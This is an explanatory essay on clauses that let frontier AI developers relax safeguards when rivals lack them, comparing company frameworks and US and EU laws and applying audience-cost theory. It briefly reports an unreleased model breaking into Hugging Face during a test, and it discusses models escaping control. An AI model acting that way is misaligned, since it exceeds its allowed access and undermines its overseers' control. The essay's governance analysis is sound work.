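# Public declaration, justification and notice before an AI developer relaxes its safeguards

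## Safety frameworks and clauses that let a developer relax them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework, a policy setting out the safeguards the company will apply when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of severe harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens or software that monitors for misuse.

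METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer has to add protection. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and nine contain conditions for calling off a release. The details differ considerably. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one developer may promise to delete a dangerous model's weights while another promises only to pause work on it.

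Safety frameworks usually commit a developer to certain measures if its model gains certain capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users in case some requests get through, or give access only to people it trusts. The framework also covers models that cause harm without a malicious user. Safeguards for that case include human and AI oversight of the model's actions and tight limits on what the model can access.

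Many of these measures are voluntary, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats as both a possible limitation and a source of flexibility. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still writes its own and can include exceptions.

### Why a developer would want an exception

Safeguards take money and time. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring samples every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model handles and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*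 (2026). Other safeguards mainly take time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in sealed environments with no live internet connection and requiring a safety review before each new stage, and it acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases.

A developer that bears these costs may find that a competitor doesn't. Some frameworks therefore contain what can be called a rival-conditional clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. OpenAI's framework has one: if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", as the company put it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the document. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.)

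In a hypothetical case, developers A and B have models with the same dangerous capability. A has a safeguard against misuse of that capability, but B releases its model without one. A would earn $5 million a day by dropping its safeguard, and its next model is 120 days away. Dropping the safeguard immediately is therefore worth $600 million (120 × $5 million), before subtracting anything A might lose by doing so.

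The argument for letting A relax its safeguard is based on marginal risk, meaning the difference in risk that one model makes compared with some baseline. Before B's release, A's safeguard kept would-be attackers from using the dangerous capability. If attackers can now use B's model instead, A is giving up $600 million for a measure that no longer makes the world appreciably safer, and it could spend the money on something that does. A may also lose customers to B while it keeps the safeguard, which would move more of the world's AI use to the model with no protection.

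This argument is reasonable. Even its critics Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that scaling back safeguards seems sensible on its face when a similarly capable model lacks equivalent protection. They also suspect a commercial motive that none of the frameworks they examined states openly, which is that strict safeguards may put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI has since been more open about this disadvantage, writing in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that pausing training of its most capable models that September came "at a real competitive cost". It used this to argue for standards that all developers share rather than for relaxing its own.

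### When the safeguard still does some good

The argument works only if A is right about B and about what follows from B's release. Williams and colleagues break this judgement into steps that are all difficult.

Developer A first has to establish that developer B's model has the dangerous capability. Developers have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold that called for them. A may have little evidence about B's model except B's publications, and B has commercial reasons to make its model sound impressive.

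A then has to establish that B lacks an equivalent safeguard. B may keep its safeguards confidential, and users can't detect some of them. OpenAI, which has a clause that depends on this kind of knowledge, wrote in November 2026 that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The difficulty depends on how B releases its model. If B publishes the weights, anyone can download and test the model, and B's monitoring can't prevent misuse of the downloaded copies. If B offers the model only through its own website, A can try dangerous requests and see which ones get an answer, but it can't see what B does afterwards about the person who asked.

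Even if A gets both of these right, its safeguard may still do some good. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may already be using A's model, and may never have heard of B's or may find it awkward to run. The two models may also be good at different parts of the job, so that someone with unrestricted access to both gets further than with either alone. Williams and colleagues think this last problem is the most likely to defeat the argument in misuse cases.

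The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. In cases of misuse, a second unprotected model might add little risk because an attacker needs only one. But each model that might escape its developer's control is a separate hazard. If B's model has a 1% chance of escaping and A's unprotected model has another, independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. A has nearly doubled the total risk, even though its model is no more dangerous than B's. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact and increase the danger, which is more speculative and isn't assumed in this calculation.

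Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users exposed. But most such harms fall well short of the "severe harm" that OpenAI's framework addresses, so this growth is a weaker objection to the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards.

There is a narrow case for a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival lacks them. The case is strongest where the danger is misuse, the rival's model is easy to find and use, and outsiders can test that model. It gives very little support to a developer that wants to relax its protection against a model escaping because a competitor has no such protection.

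### Pretexts and cascades

The problem with the clause is that A earns the same $600 million whether its claim about B is true, mistaken or made up.

An invocation is A's claim that the condition in the clause has been met. It is pretextual if the developer wants to relax its safeguards for other reasons and knows, or does not care, that the condition is unmet. In a variant of the example, B does have a safeguard, a team that reviews suspicious accounts, and A's engineers have good reason to think so. A's managers want the $600 million. They run a few dangerous requests through B's model, get some answers, ask no further questions and announce that B has no comparable protection. From outside, this looks much the same as an honest mistake, and it may look the same as an honest and correct invocation, because in all three cases A can point to dangerous answers from B's model.

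Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. By the summer of 2026, there was some evidence that competitors' conduct had become a common explanation for weakening safety commitments. The summary of the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". This does not show that the explanation was a pretext, because a company that points to its rivals may be describing them accurately. The claim also concerns only pledges to pause, which are one part of a safety framework.

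Even honest uses of these clauses can do damage if they set off a cascade, in which one developer's relaxation leads others to relax in turn. Suppose B, a small company, releases a model without a safeguard, and Developer C keeps its own safeguard on because few people use B's model. Then A, a market leader, invokes its clause and drops its safeguard too. C's clause now applies more clearly than before, because a large competitor has no safeguard. C relaxes, and Developer D can then cite both A and C. Each developer can be telling the truth about its competitors, and D's claim is true because A and C acted on theirs.

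Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow way that safeguards could erode across the industry. In the fast one, a single developer relaxes its safeguards and others rush to follow, so the least responsible company in effect sets the industry's standard. In the slow one, each developer makes a small reduction that looks harmless by itself, and the reductions add up without anyone tracking the total. They note that the same reasoning would sound odd from an airline, since it is hard to imagine one persuading its regulator that it may cut back on safety because a competitor has had more deaths. Unlike an airline, which has a regulator to persuade, a frontier developer that invokes its own clause may be the only judge of whether the condition holds.

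The worst combination is a pretext that starts a cascade. If developer A uses a false claim about developer B to justify dropping a real safeguard, developers C and D can then truthfully cite A's change to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

### From a rival's release to the reaction

A developer could invoke its clause in a meeting, switch off the safeguard that afternoon and tell nobody. Outsiders would find out from a leak or an accident, if at all. The alternative is to put some steps between the decision and its effect. In the example, the full sequence would run like this:

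1. B releases its model without the safeguard (the rival's release).
2. A claims that B's release meets the condition in A's clause (the invocation).
3. A states publicly that it will drop its own safeguard (the declaration).
4. A publishes its reasons, with the evidence about B's model and about the effect on overall risk (the justification).
5. A keeps the safeguard running for a fixed time after the declaration (the notice period).
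6. A drops the safeguard and begins to earn the extra $5 million a day (the relaxation).
7. B, other developers, customers, employees and governments respond (the reaction).

The order of these steps is partly a design choice. A company could publish its reasons with the declaration or some days later, and reactions can begin as soon as the declaration is out. If other developers react by relaxing their own safeguards, the sequence starts again, with company A now in the position of the rival.

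The third, fourth and fifth steps are the ones a rule could require. The rule would be meant to deter developers from invoking the clause on a pretext, and to give rivals time to correct course before one relaxation sets off others. Declaration is supposed to publicly tie A to the decision, so that people who dislike it can punish A for it. Justification is supposed to make A back up "B has no comparable safeguard" with specific claims that outsiders can check and, if A is bluffing, disprove. Notice is supposed to give B time to add the missing safeguard, or others time to object, while A's safeguard is still in place.

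A notice period also costs A $5 million in forgone earnings for each day of waiting, whether A's claim about B is true or false.

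## What company policies and laws require when safeguards change

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists what the company must do if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. The list does not include a waiting period, so a developer in Developer A's position would not have to delay even one day, at a cost of $5 million a day. Other company policies and the laws on safety frameworks have much the same gap, although they differ in whom a developer must tell and how much it must explain.

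### What OpenAI's clause demands

The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Critical, the level above High, covers models that could create a new kind of threat, such as by letting an expert develop a novel pathogen. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only in the same capability area. For example, if a competitor released a model that helps people make pathogens without comparable safeguards, that wouldn't justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

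OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, set a standard of proof or name anyone outside the company who has to agree. Under the framework's general rules, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. If A had the same rules, the managers who wanted the $600 million would also judge the evidence about B, and only their own board could overrule them.

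OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This turns the marginal-risk argument into a test OpenAI has to pass. If applied honestly, the test would rule out many relaxations that involve loss of control, because a second model that might escape adds a hazard of its own. But OpenAI does the assessment itself, and the clause doesn't require it to publish the result.

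OpenAI must then "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". One sentence on its website, such as "we have adjusted our biological safeguards", would probably be enough. It wouldn't need to name the rival, describe the evidence or give a date. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to let rivals correct course, because a rival can't easily fix a missing safeguard if it doesn't know that OpenAI is complaining about it.

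The framework also does not specify whether the acknowledgement comes before or after the change. In the post announcing the framework, OpenAI wrote that it "would first" confirm the facts, acknowledge the adjustment and assess the risk, which suggests that it would tell the public beforehand. Even then, it could switch off the safeguard within an hour of announcing the change.

The last condition is the most useful one against a cascade. OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and must share information to validate that claim. Suppose developer A's filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and developer B's stops 10. A could weaken its filter to stop only 11 and still meet this condition, although it might fail the test on overall risk. If C and D followed the same clause, they could weaken their safeguards too, but would have to stay above whichever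 rival they cited. The industry could sink towards B's level without going below it, which gives some protection against a race to the bottom, but little if B has no safeguards.

OpenAI has to share information only about its claim that it remains more protective than its rival. It doesn't promise to publish its evidence that the rival's model is dangerous, or its reasons for thinking overall risk won't rise. Some evidence about the rival would probably come out anyway, because OpenAI can't show that its protection is better without also describing the rival's. But an outsider who wanted to test OpenAI's whole argument for relaxing its safeguards would get only one part of it.

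### OpenAI's ordinary safety review

OpenAI may not need the clause, because under Section 4.2 of the same framework, its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment. The group judges that risk from rivals' models that have crossed the capability thresholds and any public evidence of how those rivals protect them.

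So a rival's conduct can affect the decision in two ways. Under section 4.3, OpenAI lowers its requirement and must acknowledge doing so. Under section 4.2, the group could keep the same requirement ("sufficiently minimize" the risk) but conclude that weaker safeguards now meet it. The conditions in section 4.3 wouldn't apply then, so OpenAI wouldn't have to acknowledge an adjustment or keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

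OpenAI separately promises to publish information about major deployments, including its reasons for deploying and, for models above the High threshold, the safeguards in place. A careful reader might notice if one year's list of safeguards is shorter than the previous year's. But the company can redact or summarise these disclosures, and the promise covers deployments, so it is less helpful when OpenAI weakens a safeguard on a model it has already released.

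Rivals have less influence on whether a model counts as dangerous. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from tools in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when competitors release unprotected models, so OpenAI can't use those releases to argue that its own model no longer reaches the High threshold.

All of this wording dates from April 2025, and the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could tighten the clause or drop it. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI doesn't promise to warn anyone before such a change. The text calls the framework a "living document" that the company will review at least once a year, and proposed changes go through the same internal process as other decisions. The text comes with a change log, but OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing one for future versions.

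### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a similar exception. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

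Anthropic's clause is looser than OpenAI's in most respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, and didn't promise to remain more protective than that rival or to share evidence. Its only addition is a duty to lobby for regulation, which would make it somewhat awkward to relax safeguards quietly, because Anthropic would have to tell officials that the situation was dangerous while contributing to the danger.

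Version 2.2 had a better rule for changes to the policy itself. Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log. Its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. But the rule set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could publish a change and act on it a minute later. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply if Anthropic invoked an exception already in the policy, since doing so would not change the policy.

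Version 3, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, gives competitors a larger role and their own appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's commitment to hold back development when it can't make its models safe enough now depends on whether it has a significant lead. This makes a declaration harder to require. Anthropic would have had to decide to lower a safeguard under the old footnote, but the new commitment stops applying if a rival catches up, so there is no decision to announce and no text to amend.

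In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations across the field adopted similar ones. The framework didn't include a test for deciding whether they had, or a procedure for telling the public.

Meta's definition of critical risk depends partly on what its competitors' models can do. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that Meta lists. If a competitor's model already enables the scenario, Meta's model arguably doesn't do so uniquely. A company with this definition can end up with lighter obligations because a competitor behaved badly, without lowering any safeguard that its framework required. This approach is close to the opposite of OpenAI's, which uses a fixed 2021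 baseline.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

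A developer can put a change into effect up to 30 days before publishing it. If A removed a safeguard from its framework and waited the full 30 days to publish, it would earn $150 million (30 × $5 million) before telling the public. By then C and D might have noticed the change in A's product and reacted without seeing A's reasons.

The statute doesn't specify what a justification has to contain, so "Competitors have released similar models without this protection" might count as one. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The duty probably does more to prevent secret changes to a developer's framework than to prevent poorly justified ones.

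New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the California model, with the same 30-day period and duty to publish a justification. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the European Union, by contrast, a regulator sees more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must give the European Commission's AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update, with a change log describing what changed and why. The AI Office gets an essentially unredacted version, while the public gets a summary only if one is needed to deal with the risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act behind the Code binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or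 €15 million, whichever is higher.

Five business days is much shorter than 30 days, and a regulator that sees the unredacted document can more easily detect a bluff. But the five days begin when the company confirms the update, so the AI Office may still learn of the update after it has been made. The Code also sets no period for the AI Office to object before the company acts.

Another duty in the Code comes closer to advance scrutiny. Signatories write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if something seriously undermines that explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market. This could apply to a developer that retrained its model to refuse fewer requests. It's less clear that it would apply to one that did not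 change the model but switched off a separate filter or cut the team that reviews suspicious accounts.

### Changing a safeguard without changing the framework

These laws mostly concern changes to a document, and a developer can often lower a safeguard without changing the document. If A's framework already allows it to relax safeguards when a rival lacks comparable protection, using that exception follows the framework and doesn't clearly modify it, so the 30-day duty may never arise. Similarly, if the framework vaguely promises only "appropriate monitoring", A can replace a good monitor with a less effective one without changing the text.

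The conditions in a rival-conditional clause can fill this gap if they have legal force. If the framework that A published under the California law included OpenAI's section 4.3, the attorney general could penalise A for relaxing its safeguards without publicly acknowledging it.

But OpenAI's rival-conditional clause appears only in its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* published in May 2026, to meet the California law and to provide the public summary that the EU Code calls for. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a relaxation publicly therefore looks voluntary, although the company still couldn't lawfully make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic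 risk.

OpenAI amends the newer document much as the California law requires. Its legal team oversees updates, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its justifications in a change log "within 30 days of the update", the same deadline as in the law. It hasn't added a requirement to give notice beforehand. It also reassesses the framework at least once every 12 months.

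The two-document arrangement could also make it harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards. The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no explicit exception for what rivals do. A relaxation that satisfied section 4.3 might therefore still breach the governance framework. It is hard to say how much this would restrain the company, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments.

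Anthropic also keeps two documents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so that what it submits under the law is separate from its real policy. A reasonable argument for this separation is that companies might promise less if every ambitious promise became legally enforceable. But the duty to publish and justify changes may then not cover the document that contains a company's most important commitments.

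A framework that does only what the law requires may not be very protective. METR (2025) published a sample framework drawn mainly from the EU Code, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for stricter rules. Neither proposal would clearly require a developer to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards or to wait before doing so.

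In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors, which would give researchers time for safety tests and better security.

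That wait would apply before a company moves to a more powerful model, so a developer could still remove a filter from the model it already sells without waiting. Still, the proposal is a useful precedent, because the head of a leading developer has accepted that the law could make companies wait two or three months while others check their work. Anthropic also said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

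Other parts of the plan could make a notice rule less necessary. As described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. If the law fixed a minimum level of protection, A couldn't go below it whatever B had done, so a clause letting A relax its safeguards in response to a rival would matter only for safeguards above the minimum. Evaluators inside the company might also notice an unannounced relaxation, though this would help outsiders only if the evaluators could report it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that a federal law should mostly set a floor and leave states free to go further. Under such a law, a state could add its own notice period.

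Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen over time as safety methods and human abilities improved, rather than in response to a competitor's bad behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan is too general to tell whether a developer would have to explain itself to anyone before relaxing its safeguards.

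### The requirements side by side

None of the instruments in the table sets a minimum notice period between telling people about a change and making it. Most require a declaration of some kind, although some allow it to come after the change. Most also require the developer to publish or report some justification, but few specify what evidence it must contain.

| Instrument | Who hears about it | Reasons required | Before or after the change | Minimum notice | Outside sanction |
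|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, section 4.3 | The public | Information showing that its safeguards still exceed the rival's | Not stated | None | None specified |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, material updates | The public and two company boards | A justification in a change log | Publication up to 30 days after | None | California penalties |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, competitor footnote | US government, through the case for regulation | An acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI | Not stated | None | None specified |
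| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, policy changes | The public | A record of the differences | Before | None | None specified |
| California, SB 53 | The public | A justification | Up to 30 days after | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public | A justification | Up to 30 days after | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code, framework updates | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary | A change log saying how and why | Within five business days of confirming the update | None | Fines under the AI Act |
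| EU Code, deliberate model changes that undermine the risk case | The AI Office | A new risk assessment and updated model report | Assessment and report finished before the changed model goes on the market | None | Fines under the AI Act |

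## How a public declaration can make relaxation costly

The fines in the table are mostly for failing to report a change, so a developer that announces a permitted relaxation and goes ahead may owe nothing. For a declaration to discourage Developer A from relaxing its safeguards, most of the consequences have to come from the people who hear it.

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty that observers impose on an actor that departs from a public commitment. They developed the idea to explain how one government could believe another's threat to go to war.

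### Pledging a reputation

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

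Putting a reputation at stake can have the same effect as the $5,000. If union leaders have convinced their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2, they can't easily accept $1.60, and the employer knows it. But Schelling pointed out that this works only if other people know both the original position and the final outcome, which is impossible if the outcome can't be observed.

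AI safeguards often don't meet this condition. Anyone can read A's promise in its framework, but people outside the company can't see whether its monitoring software is still running. A duty to declare is useful mainly because it requires A to report any departure from the promise.

### Fearon's crisis game

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled the idea as a formal game and introduced the term "audience costs". Two states are in a public dispute over a prize. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate by prolonging the confrontation. A leader who backs down loses the prize and incurs an audience cost, which is larger the longer the dispute has lasted.

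*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models a dispute between two leaders over a prize worth *v*. Each side loses *w* in a war, and a leader who backs down at time *t* loses *c* × *t*, where *c* is the speed at which that leader's audience cost rises. Suppose the prize is worth 10, each side would lose 6 in a war, and the first leader's audience cost rises by 2 a week. After three weeks, she would lose as much by backing down as by going to war, and from then on she would rather fight. The second leader's audience cost rises by only 1 a week, so he reaches that point after six weeks.

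If both leaders know all of these numbers, the second gives way on the first day. He knows that his opponent won't back down after week three, and that he would then have to back down himself and lose 3. If he backs down now, he loses nothing. The leader with the harsher audience gets the prize without a fight.

In Fearon's own version, each leader knows how damaging a war would be for her but can only guess how damaging it would be for her opponent. The growing audience cost helps them learn about each other, because a leader who really wants to avoid war has a reason to back down before the penalty for doing so grows large. Fearon concluded that democracies, where voters can punish a leader, should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

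A leader can sometimes do better with a milder audience. Özyurt changes one assumption, so that some leaders are stubborn and will never back down. A bluffing leader with a mild audience tends to give up early, so when a leader with such an audience holds out, his opponent quickly becomes convinced that he is serious. This can give him the advantage when the prize is small compared with the losses from war, or when each side already thinks the other is quite likely to be stubborn.

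Fearon's comparison between democracies and other states has a parallel among AI developers. A company that has built its reputation on safety has much more to lose by announcing a relaxation than a company that nobody trusted. A duty to declare would therefore restrain the more careful developers most.

In the game, audience costs can also hold a developer to a bad plan. Once Developer A has announced that it will relax its safeguards, it may be embarrassed to change its mind even if Developer B adds the missing safeguard. This is a problem for notice periods, which begin with such an announcement.

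### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to show that she means what she says. She can tie her hands by doing something that will hurt her only if she doesn't follow through, such as making a promise to voters who would be angry if she broke it. Or she can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, so that the money is spent whatever she does later. In the equilibrium of Fearon's game, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal.

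Most of this research concerns threats, whereas a safety framework is a promise of restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same distinction to restraint, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could make the promise, wait until it had the AI and then break it. Similarly, if the eventual gain is large enough, an aggressive government will also accept sunk costs, so accepting them doesn't prove good intentions.

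Both of Patell and Guest's arguments apply to A, although they are writing about states and a possible shift in world power, where the stakes are far larger than A's $600 million. A penalty has to exceed what a dishonest developer expects to gain, and a cost that every developer would accept doesn't show which of them is honest.

It is also unclear whether leaders would tie their own hands voluntarily. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that US presidents often handle crises with modest stakes out of public view, partly because public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more damaging. A's managers would have much the same reason to relax safeguards quietly, so declaration probably has to be compulsory. A compulsory declaration isn't a signal of honesty in Fearon's sense, though, because honest and dishonest developers both have to make it. A still chooses whether to invoke the clause, knowing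 that it must do so publicly.

### Why an audience would punish

Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, offered an explanation based on competence for why voters would punish a leader for breaking her word, even if keeping it would mean a pointless war. In Smith's game, a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters use outcomes to judge ability. Leaders like to make tough statements, which deter enemies and look good at home. In equilibrium, only the least competent leaders break their promises. Voters can therefore infer from a broken promise that they have a poor leader, which gives them reason to replace her.

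Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a blog post about a later study, likewise reports that domestic audiences care more about a leader's perceived competence than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation. We need experiments and historical evidence to learn how strongly real audiences punish leaders.

If Smith is right, an audience should punish A to the extent that A's conduct reveals something bad about it. Announcing a relaxation reveals little, because a well-run developer might also relax if a rival really had no protection. Getting caught in a lie about B reveals a lot, because a company that invents evidence about a competitor might also invent evidence about its own models. Customers and regulators who rely on its evidence about those models have a good reason to stop trusting the company.

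### The promise and the claim

Developer A's invocation of its clause involves two commitments. The first is the promise in its framework to keep the safeguard, and any relaxation departs from that promise, whether or not B has a comparable safeguard. The second is A's claim that the clause's condition has been met, and invoking the clause departs from this commitment only if the claim is false.

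An honest A arguably hasn't broken its promise, because the framework always contained the exception. That is a good reason to expect a fairly mild reaction to an honest relaxation. Governments also write exceptions into their promises. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands in commitments to go to war. Every alliance treaty since 1945 has contained flexible language that lets a state stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty, so Reiter finds no clear violations.

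Schelling noted that people who retreat from a commitment need an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the commitment itself. A rival-conditional clause gives A an excuse that it wrote in advance. But many people will have heard of A's promise without reading the exception, and others will think the exception was a bad idea, so A would probably face some criticism even if everything it said about B were true.

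A declaration does much more to expose a broken promise than a false statement. Once A announces that it is dropping its safeguard, everyone knows about the change, but they still don't know whether B had a safeguard.

In Fearon's terms, criticism for relaxing is a tied-hands cost with respect to A's promise, because A can avoid it by keeping the safeguard. But it doesn't commit A to telling the truth. Once a developer has decided to relax, the criticism is effectively unavoidable, and it is the same whether the developer is honest or lying.

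Suppose this fee is the only cost. Before the fee, relaxing is worth $600 million to A whether its claim is true or false, so any fee that deters A from relaxing on a false claim also deters it from relaxing on a true one. With a $100 million fee, A nets $500 million by relaxing in either case. With a $700 million fee, A would lose $100 million in either case, so it would keep its safeguard.

A flat fee might discourage an honest developer before a dishonest one. If B really has no safeguard, A would only be offering what customers can already get from B. But if B does have one, A would be the only developer selling the unrestricted product and might earn more than $5 million a day.

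It can still be better to discourage some honest relaxations, because a safeguard may do some good even when a rival lacks one, particularly against loss of control. Honest relaxations can also start a cascade, and a declaration requirement that deters the first may prevent the rest. But the deterrent effect is likely to weaken as the cascade goes on. Newspapers that put Developer A's announcement on the front page may barely cover the same announcement from Developer D a month later, and D can point out that A did it first.

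### Who is watching

People learn different things about A and have different ways to respond:

| Audience | What they can observe | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Which requests the two companies' models answer | Cancel, or switch to another developer |
| Staff | A's internal evidence about B, and often the managers' real reasons | Object, resign, or tell a regulator or the press |
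| Investors | Public statements, financial results and some private briefings | Sell, press the board, or sue if A misled them |
| Governments | Published documents, and whatever else the law lets them demand | Investigate, fine, stop buying, or pass stricter laws |
| Rival developers | Their own safeguards, and A's product from the outside | Contradict A, compete for its customers, or relax too |
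| The public | News reports and their own use of the product | Put pressure on governments and companies |

The people with the most power to hurt A financially are often poorly informed, and some of them benefit from the relaxation. A's extra $5 million a day comes from customers who prefer the product without the safeguard, while any harm may fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many potential harms from AI affect third parties. A customer who gets more useful answers and doesn't bear the harm has little selfish reason to leave. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about American voters, who may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seems to gain from it.

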